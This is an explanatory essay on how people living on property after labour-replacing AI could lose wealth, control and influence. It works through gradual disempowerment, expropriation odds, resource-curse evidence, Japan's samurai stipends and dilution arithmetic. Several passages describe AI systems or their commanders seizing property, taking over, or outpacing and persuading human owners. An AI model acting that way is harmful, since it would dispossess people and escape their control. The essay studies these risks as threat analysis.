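# How humans who no longer produce could lose their property and influence: dilution, scams, persuasion, blackmail and takeover

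## What it means to own property without producing

Economists and AI researchers have discussed a future in which AI and robots do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people. Such labour-replacing AI would leave most people living on what they own or on money from the state. A non-producing owner is a person in this position, whose work nobody needs to buy. Someone whose income comes mainly from assets is also called a rentier, an older term. Some writers expect non-producing owners to be very rich because they would own the machines. Others argue that they would be easy to dispossess and would lose their property or any real control over it, perhaps slowly and lawfully, perhaps in a sudden seizure of power. No society has yet fully replaced human labour, so every claim about life afterwards is conditional on that happening.

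In that world, a household might consist of two adults who used to earn wages but no longer can, because machines do all the work they know how to do for less money. They own a house and some shares, many in the companies that run the machines. The state also pays them a monthly transfer income, meaning money that requires no work in return, such as a pension or a basic income. They live comfortably, and their dividends alone might exceed their old salaries.

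In each case, the household has a claim that other people must recognise and enforce. The house is theirs because a land registry lists them as owners, a court would side with them against a squatter, and police would carry out the court's order. The shares are entries in a ledger, and they have value as long as directors pay dividends to the people listed. The monthly payment depends on a statute that the next legislature can repeal.

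In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi also treats property as dependent on others' restraint, though he thinks AI systems would have reasons to leave human property alone. His example is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The law forbids the rest of the United States to take it, but the other forty-nine states could change the law. In his account, they hold back because everyone fears being next once expropriation (taking property by force or law without full compensation) becomes normal. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the more extreme possibility that AI might disrupt things so thoroughly that ordinary property relations lose their meaning and no claim is left to enforce.

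The household could lose its title, its effective control or its political influence, and it can lose one without losing the others. Title is the legal record of ownership. The couple lose it if a state nationalises their house or if they sign the house over to a fraudster. Effective control is the ability to decide what happens to an asset. If the couple keep their shares but cannot follow, question or outvote the AI managers who run the company, they have title but very little control. Political influence is the ability to shape the rules that title and control depend on, by voting, lobbying, striking or protesting.

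Dispossession here means losing title to property or effective control of it, whether lawfully or not. A household that loses only its influence still has its property, but it has lost one of the means of defending it. The monthly payment is the most exposed part of the couple's income because they hold no title to it, and only their influence or somebody's goodwill keeps it from being cut.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

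*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people keep significant wealth and purchasing power, but their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

A falling share of the world's wealth can lead to a fall in what the couple can buy, as in this invented example. Suppose their wealth and income grow tenfold while the world's wealth grows a thousandfold. Their share of the total falls to a hundredth of what it was. Now suppose that AI operations bid for land and energy until food and heating cost twenty times as much. The couple's income now buys half the food and heating it used to, even though nobody has stolen anything from them and they still have title to their property.

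Kulveit and colleagues give competition for land, energy and raw materials as one mechanism for the absolute case. Another is neglect. If human customers account for a tiny part of spending, companies may stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive, though entertainment could stay cheap and plentiful.

Their wider argument has six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states at present give people more or less what they want, though nothing guarantees it.
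2. This happens partly because people steer these systems on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these influences weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Failures spread between systems, since economic power can buy policy and policy can produce more economic power.
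6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable to sustain themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues count that last state as an existential catastrophe. Their argument does not depend on AI systems plotting. They also regard relative disempowerment as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity would no longer direct resources towards ends it had chosen. That is a value judgement, and someone who cares mostly about living standards could accept all six claims and still not worry much about relative disempowerment.

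### From rich retirees to dispossessed ones

The economist Bryan Caplan set out an optimistic version of this idea in *What the Future Holds*, after a conversation with the economist Robin Hanson. In his scenario, intelligent machines would be cheap, near-perfect substitutes for people, so wages would fall to subsistence for humans and machines alike. Humans would still consume far more than subsistence because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots would have only their wages. Caplan's slogan, which readers were quoting on the economics site Econlib by May 2011, was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". It refers to Julian Simon, an economist who expected growing populations to become richer, and Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to push wages down to subsistence.

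Hanson developed the picture in *The Age of Em*, a book about a world in which software emulations of human brains, or "ems", do the work. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said that all humans would quickly have to retire, though collectively they would be rich and get richer fast. But a person who entered that world with nothing would have no assets to grow, so Hanson advised making sure beforehand that everyone has assets or insurance. He also wrote in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings today could keep many descendants alive, provided property rights are secure tomorrow.

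In a 2016 exchange with Hanson on Econlib, Caplan himself doubted that those rights would be secure. Hanson had argued that ordinary humans could reasonably hope to become the retirees of the new world, because ems might hesitate to expropriate people who shared their legal, financial and political systems. Caplan answered that ems think so fast that they live through millennia in one human year. He estimated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%.

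If the risk of expropriation is a constant and independent 0.5% per generation, the chance of at least one expropriation in *n* generations is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which reaches 40% at about 100 generations. Hanson's typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, so one human year holds 1,000 em years, or 40 generations of 25 years each, and the chance of expropriation in one human year is about 18%. This figure depends heavily on the assumed speed, and the 0.5% is itself a guess. Independence is also doubtful, because a legal order that has survived fifty generations may be safer than a new one, or its owners may have grown weaker. Even so, a small risk of losing everything becomes a large one if people face it often enough.

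Hanson replied that a reasonable hope is "quite different" from an assurance, and that he could say little about what would follow the year or two of the em era. Caplan was not satisfied. But in the same exchange he dismissed the complaint that humans would no longer be at the centre of things, asking whether anyone should pity General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling cars. He feared that humans would lose their property, but saw nothing to regret in their losing their economic role while they kept that property. Kulveit and colleagues worry about humans losing that role even if they keep their property.

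A reader of Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2*, a post answering the philosopher David Chalmers, also objected that property ownership is only a social and political convention. More recently, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, asked in *Dos Capital* why anyone should presume that humans keep most or all capital over time. Their share could shrink even without brain emulations, and even if everyone obeys the law. Human owners could keep everything they started with and still own only a small part of the economy, because most new wealth would go to others.

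### The premises and the routes

The argument for dispossession comes down to four premises:

1. Labour-replacing AI arrives, and most people stop producing anything that others need.
2. People's hold on their property, and their say in politics, depended partly on their producing.
3. Other parties gain both the means and the motive to take what non-producing owners have. These could be AI systems, the people who command them, or a state that no longer needs its citizens.
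4. No safeguard holds, whether law, custom, technical control over AI or the self-interest of the would-be takers.

If all four are true, non-producing owners lose their property, their influence or both.

Being productive cannot be the only thing that protects an owner's property, because pensioners produce little and most of them keep their houses. But pensioners live in states that still depend on other citizens. Kulveit told CBS News, for *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, that states need people because people pay taxes and fight in the military. Under full replacement, people would do neither, so today's pensioners are weak evidence about what would happen to owners then.

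Much of the disagreement concerns safeguards. One working safeguard is enough to defeat the argument, but it must keep working for as long as people live on their property, so Caplan's point about compounding applies to it.

A thief or a revolutionary government needs a motive to take the couple's house, but gradual dilution requires no motive. The couple's shares become a smaller part of total wealth if newcomers gain wealth faster than existing owners do.

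The routes to dispossession therefore differ in how fast they work and in how far the owner goes along with them.

| Route | Pace | The owner's consent | What the household would probably lose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Slow | Agrees to each transaction | Share of wealth, then influence |
| Persuasion | Mostly slow | Agrees, under pressure from a very capable persuader | Control, or an independent vote |
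| Scams | Quick for each victim, slow across a population | Agrees on the basis of lies | Title |
| Blackmail | Quick or drawn out | Gives in to a threat | Control or title |
| Confiscation by a new regime | Fast | None | Title |
| Takeover by AI systems or the people who command them | Sudden | None | Influence and control, then title |

These losses involve different degrees of consent. A scam victim agrees to a transfer she would have refused had she known the facts, while a blackmail victim knows the facts but agrees under threat. One kind of loss can also make another more likely. A population that had lost influence through dilution for thirty years would struggle to resist a sudden confiscation.

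### How far people are from having stopped producing

At the end of 2026, the first premise, that humans no longer produce, is still far from true, at least in the United States, where the data are good. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026) reports a labour force of 170.5 million in November, 61.8% of the relevant population. About 6.9 million of those people were unemployed, so roughly 163.6 million were working.

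Hiring was weak, but AI does not seem to be the main cause. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November while unemployment dipped to 4%, according to *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The newspaper attributed the low demand for new jobs to retirements and immigration restrictions, which leave fewer people competing for work, and said the boom in AI investment was adding jobs in factories and construction. But Samuel Tombs of the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics expected hiring to slow in early 2027, partly because companies are using AI for work that people used to do.

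Labour's share of income looks more like what the argument predicts. It was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues cite a share of around 60% of GDP, stable for over a century, but from a different data series. The decline is a poor measure of how far workers have been replaced. It has gone on for decades, and Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes it to weaker unions, globalisation and, possibly, more recently, AI. Hours worked in the non-farm business sector rose slightly in the third quarter, so Americans were working about as much as before but receiving a smaller share of the income.

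Firms' use of AI is growing quickly. The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function, and the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering late September and early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculates a recent average of 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees. He also notes that the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so earlier figures are not comparable. The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, to ask about "Super Intelligence", which may distort the next results.

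Firms can use AI without replacing anyone. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on a survey from the winter of 2025–26, reports that 66% of the firms using AI did so only to assist workers with their tasks, and that 2% of firms had AI-related job cuts. Firms that had spread AI across more of their functions were more likely to report cuts, so cuts may become more common as firms use AI more widely.

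Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, much higher than the Census Bureau's figure, which comes from a different sample and a different question. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment at their own firm over the previous three years. Executives predicted that it would cut employment by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%. Both groups were judging their own firms over a short period, so their answers are weak evidence about whether or when labour-replacing AI might arrive.

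## What protects people who own but do not produce

Owners may be safe partly because others need their work. Kulveit and colleagues describe two kinds of influence that people have over institutions: explicit control, which they exercise deliberately through votes and purchases, and implicit control, which they have because institutions need them. For example, a government funded by income tax does better when its citizens are healthy, educated and employed, whatever its ministers think of them.

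The need for soldiers also restrains a government, because angering the population angers soldiers' families, and soldiers can refuse orders. Citizens also staff the courts and offices that carry out evictions and pay pensions, and they use some discretion in applying the law. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that this dependence pushed states towards wider political rights. Autocrats depend on people too, since even a totalitarian regime needs staff for its secret police.

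Implicit control would probably disappear first, because nobody has to abolish it. The state relies a little less on wage taxes each time a firm replaces a worker, and no parliament votes on that. Ending elections, by contrast, takes a deliberate act that people can see and oppose. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing laws mean.

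If people stopped producing, they would also lose some of the control they exercise deliberately. A strike only works on an employer who needs the strikers. A boycott needs customers with money to withhold, and most customers get their money from wages. The vote is the main tool that does not depend, at least formally, on people being useful.

The state could replace lost wages with transfer income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens, who used to fund the state, would then depend on it for money, giving it economic leverage over the people who are supposed to control it.

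### A simple condition for seizure

Suppose a stronger party, perhaps a government, a company or a group of AI systems, considers taking property worth V. It faces three costs. R is the cost of overcoming resistance. Q is the output it loses because the owners stop working. N is lost trust, meaning the value of future dealings that others refuse because they fear the same treatment. A purely calculating taker seizes the property only if

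V > R + Q + N.

The numbers below are invented, with V fixed at 100.

| Situation | R | Q | N | Total cost | Does seizure pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners also work | 20 | 60 | 40 | 120 | No |
| Machines do the work | 20 | 0 | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| Machines do the work, but trust is worth twice as much | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100 | No |
| Machines do the work and the policing | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 | Yes |

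When the owners work, their output accounts for half of what protects them. Once machines do the work, a taker gains from seizure unless N, the value it places on trust in property, rises to at least 80. Some writers think AI systems would value trust that highly because their own holdings would depend on it. Owners who produce nothing are still safe whenever the taker would lose at least as much from resistance and broken trust as the property is worth.

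The model also treats seizure as all or nothing. Suppose a government takes only a tenth of the property, so that V is 10 and lost output is 6. If nobody revolts over a tenth, R is 0, and if most people regard the levy as an ordinary tax, N might be 1. The government then gains more than it loses by taking the tenth, even though it would have lost more than it gained by taking everything, and it can do the same again the next year.

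Its largest omissions are sympathy, law and habit. A taker who cares about the owners counts their loss against the gain from taking, and sympathy worth 40 would be enough to prevent the seizure if Q were 0 and the other values were unchanged. Law can make the calculation irrelevant, because a court may block the taking or an official may refuse to sign it. Habit matters most of the time, because few governments ever work out whether they would gain by confiscating their citizens' houses. But all three currently operate through people. A judge's respect for precedent protects the couple's house only as long as judges, or machines that share this respect, decide cases.

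### The evidence from oil states

Some states, called rentier states, get most of their income from a resource such as oil, so they can fund themselves without much help from their citizens. The resource curse is the claimed tendency of resource-rich countries to end up poorer or less democratic than comparable countries without the resource.

Rudolf Laine and Luke Drago apply this idea to AI. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those organisations' hold on power through votes or revolt. Labour-replacing AI would remove the financial reason, so schools and decent salaries would no longer pay for themselves. Laine and Drago call this the intelligence curse. In *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, part of The Intelligence Curse, the best default outcome resembles Norway, but richer, more unequal and much more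 static. In a worse outcome, the people who held capital when labour-replacing AI arrived found a permanent aristocracy.

Laine and Drago expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, ministries and army, and its oil will eventually run out, which gives it a reason to develop other industries. AI would replace the staff and would not run out. They suggest watching where states get their revenue as a warning sign. The Intelligence Curse reports that corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

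This argument relies on research about oil that is still disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that earlier studies covered short periods and could not separate the effect of oil from other lasting differences between countries. They used data going back to 1800 and statistical models that accounted for those differences, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to block democracy.

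*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reran the analysis on the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries earning at least $100 per person from oil, and at five times the rate of countries earning at least $500. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments across the developing world nationalised their oil industries. Until then, foreign companies had kept most of the profits.

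That timing supports Laine and Drago, since oil seems to have held back democracy only once governments could fund themselves from it. It also suggests that the effect depends on who collects the money. A state that fails to tax AI companies would not become a rentier state, though it might become a weak one. These results bear only indirectly on dispossession, because a dictatorship that survives differs from a democracy that starts taking its citizens' property. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, report that scholars still disagree about whether a political resource curse exists, although they see substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

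Norway suggests that the curse is not inevitable. Its sovereign wealth fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and its people have clearly benefited. Laine and Drago attribute this to Norway having a stable democracy, a competent civil service and working courts before it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, whose study of oil discoveries found that most countries became less democratic afterwards, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies. But most of Norway's state revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still work and pay income tax, so nobody knows how the state would treat its citizens if it did not need them.

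The Gulf monarchies come closer to that condition. Only about one in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates is a citizen. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work, and many citizens hold state jobs funded by oil revenue. These citizens produce little that the state could tax and have few of the political rights that Norwegians have, yet they live well and their property is fairly safe.

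*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two countries that were poor in the 1970s and later had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers expanded welfare to reduce support for a revolutionary movement they had faced in the 1960s and 1970s.

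The statistical test covers the whole world. In oil-rich states facing an organised mass movement seeking to replace the central government, secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than in oil-rich states without one. The results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements did not have the same effect, perhaps because better public services do little to satisfy people who want their own country.

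Under the seizure condition, Gulf citizens are safe with a low Q because R is high and oil makes it cheap to buy people off. Laine and Drago doubt that this would carry over to AI. They expect AI-assisted surveillance and cheap drones to make revolt hopeless, and they think a regime that bought off its population could return to repression later. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare systems to last once rulers have created them, partly because cutting benefits gives opponents an issue to organize around. But this also depends on rulers fearing their opponents, so Oman's history would be a poor guide if machines removed that fear.

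### Why pensioners keep their houses

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep their property after they stop producing. Governments in rich countries let them keep their houses and spend roughly 8% of GDP on their pensions. Britain's "triple lock" rule normally raises the state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation or 2.5%.

Voting is part of what protects retired owners today. In American presidential elections, about three quarters of citizens over 65 vote, compared with about half of those under 25. If AI replaced human labour, people who do not produce would keep their electoral advantage and might gain a larger one, since nearly every voter would then live on property or transfers. A party that proposed to cut off non-producing owners would threaten almost the entire electorate. But elections might no longer determine what governments do, in which case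 votes would offer little protection.

Family ties to workers also protect pensioners. If the state stopped paying pensions, many workers would have to house and feed their parents, so pensions protect workers' budgets as well as people they love. If all human workers were replaced, the adult children would have no wages and no more leverage than their parents. Only the relatives and friends of whoever held power would still have this protection.

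Retired people are protected partly because workers expect to grow old too, and this may be the most fragile of their protections. A forty-year-old who votes to abolish pensions is voting to abolish her own, so each generation of workers pays for the last one and expects the next to do the same. This works only if the people who pay will need the money one day. An AI system does not grow old or retire on a human pension, and the owner of an AI company has no reason to expect to need one.

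Pensioners are also less secure than they look. The United States Supreme Court held in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no contractual property right to their future Social Security benefits, so Congress can change them. Greek governments cut pensions repeatedly after 2010, when the country depended on foreign lenders, even though pensioners voted and had families. But Greek pensioners mostly kept their homes, which suggests that property people hold title to is more secure than a transfer payment.

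People who can neither work nor organise politically are a harder test of whether non-producers stay protected. Most rich countries support severely disabled people, whose output and votes cannot explain much of that support, so it must come mostly from sympathy and law. Nazi Germany murdered disabled patients after years of propaganda about what they cost healthy workers. Sympathy can therefore protect people who have no bargaining power, but only while those in charge feel it or fear others who do.

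### The samurai and their stipends

Japan's samurai lost a secure income soon after the state stopped needing them as a class. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, they were hereditary warriors and administrators whose lords paid them stipends in rice. The government that replaced the shogunate in 1868 abolished the lords' domains in 1871 and took over the stipends, which made up roughly a third of its spending. In 1873 it introduced conscription, so its army no longer depended on a warrior class.

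The government then removed the stipends in stages. In December 1873 it announced a graduated tax on them and invited holders of small stipends to exchange theirs for a lump sum, half in cash and half in bonds. For a hereditary stipend, the lump sum was six years' income. In 1875 the government converted the remaining stipends from rice to money, and in August 1876 it made the exchange for bonds compulsory.

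About 313,000 people received bonds with a total face value of roughly ¥174 million, an average of just over ¥550. The terms favoured small holders. People with the smallest stipends received bonds worth 14 years' income at 7% interest, so the interest replaced 98% of their yearly payment (14 × 7%). Those with the largest stipends received only five years' income at 5%, which replaced a quarter of theirs.

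Even the favourable terms left most samurai poor, because the domains and the new government had already cut many stipends. More than 260,000 people held the 7% bonds, with an average of about ¥415 each. This paid about ¥29 a year, or 8 sen (hundredths of a yen) a day, perhaps a third of a Tokyo labourer's wage. Samurai had once received rice, but the bond interest was fixed in yen, so when the price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880, the interest bought about half as much.

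Some samurai fought back. A rising in Saga failed in 1874, and three more broke out in western Japan within a week in October 1876. The largest, the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, drew in more than 30,000 men under Saigō Takamori, a former leader of the government. The rebels also had other grievances, including a ban on wearing swords in public. The new, largely conscript army put down the Satsuma Rebellion in about eight months, at a cost to the government of around ¥42 million, almost a quarter of the face value of the bonds.

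The government built an army that did not depend on the samurai before it took their stipends. This order mattered because it meant the government could fight them when they revolted. It also paid compensation, which probably kept many others from joining the revolt. Both choices make sense under the seizure condition, since Q was already low and R was low enough to manage.

But the samurai differ from non-producing owners in two ways. Many former samurai became officials, police officers or teachers, whereas labour-replacing AI would leave no such jobs to move into. A stipend was also a claim on the state, much like transfer income, so the samurai's fate is better evidence about the couple's monthly payment than about their house.

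### Criticism of the gradual scenario

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out revolt almost entirely. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse but ignore feedback that could slow it, such as people noticing the decline and organising against it. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12, and to the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s. Workers displaced by AI are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps cushioning job losses better than the United States, so he thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

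Jedlička's objection to how Kulveit and colleagues tell the story is fair, though they do discuss revolution and expect AI-enhanced security forces to make it much harder. He accepts that the early machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. His objection is strongest for the transition, while employers still need many workers and most police officers are human. People who wait to resist until humans are fully replaced would be at least as badly placed as the samurai were in 1877.

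In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic grants that people would lose their wages but asks why humans as a whole would lose control. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, those might stay near subsistence, as in Caplan's scenario, and governments could tax them heavily. The critic expects wealth and power to concentrate among a few people, who would see little reason to give them up. A few dozen officials and executives with honest AI advisers should be able to coordinate to stay in charge. Humans would probably all lose power only if AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers and users did not intend. The critic guesses that everyone losing power without misalignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

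That is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it offers the couple little reassurance. They would still lose what they own if a few hundred people ended up with everything, which the critic considers a real risk.

The critic also suggests that a slow problem can wait, because people will understand it better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them respond. Better understanding would help, but if implicit control fades as machines replace workers, people would be losing the power to act while they learned how to respond.

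### Keeping the state dependent on citizens

Laine and Drago see two ways out of the resource curse. A country can have institutions strong enough to share the money, or an economy that needs many people's work. The second is impossible if machines replace all human workers. That leaves the first, which would mean giving citizens a claim on the machines' output and making that claim hard to cancel.

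One option is a public capital fund that would buy shares in companies, including AI companies, and pay the returns to citizens. A fund the size of Norway's, about $300,000 per person, would produce $9,000 per person each year at a 3% return without drawing down the capital. Norway spends the money through its government budget and does not send it to individuals.

Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income, has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget deficit, vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, reducing it from about $2,050 to $1,022 per person. Alaskans still had the fund and their votes, but these did not prevent the cut. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend had to compete for funding like other state spending.

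Individual accounts would give people a firmer legal claim, but a government can take those too. Argentina nationalised its private pension funds in 2008, transferring close to $30 billion in assets to the state. A fund in which every citizen has an equal stake might still be safer than scattered private holdings, because raiding it would hurt everyone at once and so provoke more resistance. But it would also hold everything in one place, so a single law could take all of it. Such a fund would change who owns the machines, but it would not make the state depend on its citizens again.

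Token taxes would raise money from AI more directly. A token is a small unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or produces, and companies commonly charge for AI by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on each sale, so a 10% tax on $1 of tokens would raise 10 cents. Only final customers would pay it, so a business buying AI as an input to its own products would be exempt.

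Their fiscal case rests on a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood. If α is capital's share of income and ε measures how readily taxable labour shrinks under tax, the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of GDP is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

With ε set at 0.5 for illustration, a state can raise at most about 46% of GDP from labour taxes if the labour share is 60%, and less than 5% if the labour share is 5%. In the second case, the state has to tax something else.

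Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers, which run the models on their computers, to check how many tokens AI companies sell. If outside checks failed, the provider would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, it would inspect the system from the inside. The tax would go to the country where customers use the AI, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the tax might discourage innovation, that the leading AI countries might block it, and that firms running models on their own machines would be hard to monitor. They also acknowledge that a tax on computation itself may be better.

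They present the tax partly as a remedy for gradual disempowerment, but their case for this is weaker. They write that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is very hard to reconcile with the welfare gains that Eibl and Hertog describe in Oman. More importantly, a token tax gives the state another source of income that does not come from its citizens' work, which is the condition The Intelligence Curse warns about.

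A tax on final customers requires customers, but it would not bring in enough to repay the state for keeping them solvent. Suppose the state pays the couple $1,000 and they spend all of it on AI services, including a 10% tax. The state gets back about $91, so it would save about $909 by not paying them. Only votes, law, sympathy or fear would keep the payments coming.

Token taxes and public funds can pay for people's support, but they cannot replace the protection people get from being needed by the state. Irwin and colleagues want the tax in force before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens, which may be their best point. Norway built its fund while it still needed its workers, and it already had courts, newspapers and voters that could defend the fund.

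## How owners can lose their share of wealth without theft

Dilution is a slow, lawful way for owners to lose their share of wealth, and it has happened to a ruling class before. Until the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital in Europe and controlled most of its governments. Over the next 100 to 200 years they became a minor force in most industrial countries, often without a revolution. This happened even though mills, canals and railways needed enormous investment, and landowners seemed well placed to own them because they already had capital.

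### Five ways a share can shrink

Landowners' share of wealth fell partly because capital changed its form. Most capital had been farmland, whose yield was well known and varied little. Factories were riskier, but they paid better and could expand much further, so a manufacturer who began with a small loan could become richer than a family with thousands of acres. Similarly, people who own today's assets might not own the ones that pay best after full automation, such as computing hardware, robot factories or the AI systems themselves.

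Ordinary households look badly placed for such a change. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay by an economist and a podcast host, reports that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. A cheap house does not help produce chips, robots or energy. Its value comes mostly from the building and from being near other people, and very little comes from the land. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

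The couple can't fully solve this by buying a little of everything, because no fund covers the whole economy. An index fund can spread their money across large listed companies, so they needn't guess which of those will succeed. But in a period of rapid change, much of the growth happens in new firms that outsiders can't buy into. Trammell and Patel put private firms' share of American corporate capital at 19% now, up from 8% in 2000. They link the rise to secret technology, which small investors can't inspect and so won't pay much for. Some new firms also fund their growth from their own profits and hardly need investors, so their founders keep most of the shares.

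Even investors who finance a new venture rarely collect everything it earns. Suppose humans own all the computing power, and three AI-run firms each want one unit, worth 100 to one firm, 60 to another and 30 to the last. If the owners have to set a single price, their best choice is 60. They sell two units for 120 in total, and the firm that values a unit at 100 keeps a surplus of 40 that it can invest. That surplus is value leakage, the part of new wealth that goes to newcomers instead of existing owners. To capture all 190, the owners would need to keep their monopoly and charge each firm the most it would pay, which economists call perfect price discrimination.

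Feudal landlords came fairly close to this, because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield and tenants had nowhere else to go. Landlords would have struggled to do the same with a factory site, because only the industrialist knew what the factory could earn, and landlords competed for a small number of capable industrialists.

Fast growth makes any gradual loss of owners' share of wealth more serious. It probably brings high returns to people who already own capital, but it also creates so much new capital that the old capital soon becomes a small part of the total. Newcomers can take a share of each wave of new industries, and faster growth makes these waves more frequent.

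Owners can also lose control of their companies while they still hold the shares. Someone with a small stake in each of 500 companies has little reason to study any of them, and each company's managers know it far better. Shareholders can sometimes punish managers for a disaster, but they rarely direct the business. AI managers that worked faster and understood more than shareholders would widen this gap, and people might stop directing the economy long before AI systems own much of it. Loyal AI advisers as capable as the managers would help shareholders, so how much control they lose depends heavily on whether developers can build AI systems that do what their users want.

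### The arithmetic of leakage

Suppose people start out owning everything and a fraction *l* of the new wealth in each round of growth goes to newcomers. Suppose also that each round's new wealth dwarfs the old, as factories came to dwarf farmland. After one round, the original owners hold 1 − *l* of the total. In the next round, existing owners again receive 1 − *l* of the new wealth, but the newcomers from the previous round are now existing owners too. The original owners get only their own portion of it, which leaves them with (1 − *l*)². After *n* rounds, their share is

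(1 − *l*)ⁿ.

With leakage of 1%, the original owners' share falls below half after 69 rounds and below a tenth after 230. With leakage of 10%, it falls below half after seven rounds, and with leakage of 50%, it falls below 1% after seven. Leakage during the Industrial Revolution was probably far above 1%, though nobody has measured it well. A round lasts as long as new industries take to dwarf old ones. If that takes 20 years, 69 rounds last 1,380 years, and if it takes one year, they last 69 years.

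If old wealth keeps its value, the formula overstates how fast the original owners lose their share. Suppose total wealth doubles each round and the old half stays with its owners. Leakage of 1% from the new half then lowers their share by only half a percent per round, and it takes 139 rounds to fall below half. Their wealth still grows by 99% each round, even as their share shrinks toward zero.

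Leaked wealth also has to go to non-humans to reduce humanity's share. Industrialists were people, so their rise changed which families were rich but left human ownership at 100%. Trammell and Patel expect even this turnover to end after full automation, because the entrepreneurs would themselves be capital that people own and can leave to their heirs. If they are right, very little wealth will leak. For dilution to reduce humanity's share, AI systems would have to keep some of what they earn.

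### Spending and saving

Owners can also lose ground because they spend. Suppose people begin with 95% of all wealth and AI owners with 5%. Both earn the same yearly return, *r*, but people spend 3% of their wealth each year and AI owners spend nothing. Human wealth grows at *r* − 3% and AI wealth at *r*, so the gap between them is three percentage points whatever the return is. People start with 19 times as much, and with continuous compounding the two sides are equal after *t* years, where

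*t* = ln(19) / 0.03 ≈ 98.

With a gap of ten points, they are equal after about 29 years. The wider gap might come entirely from spending, or from people spending 3% and earning seven points less than AI owners because they couldn't get into the best investments.

| Gap in yearly growth | Years until the shares are equal | Years until people hold 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 294 | 589 |
| 3 points | 98 | 196 |
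| 10 points | 29 | 59 |

People keep getting richer as their share of wealth falls, provided they spend less than they earn. With a 5% return and a three-point gap in growth rates, human wealth is about seven times its starting value when the two shares become equal, while the AI owners' wealth is about 135 times its starting value.

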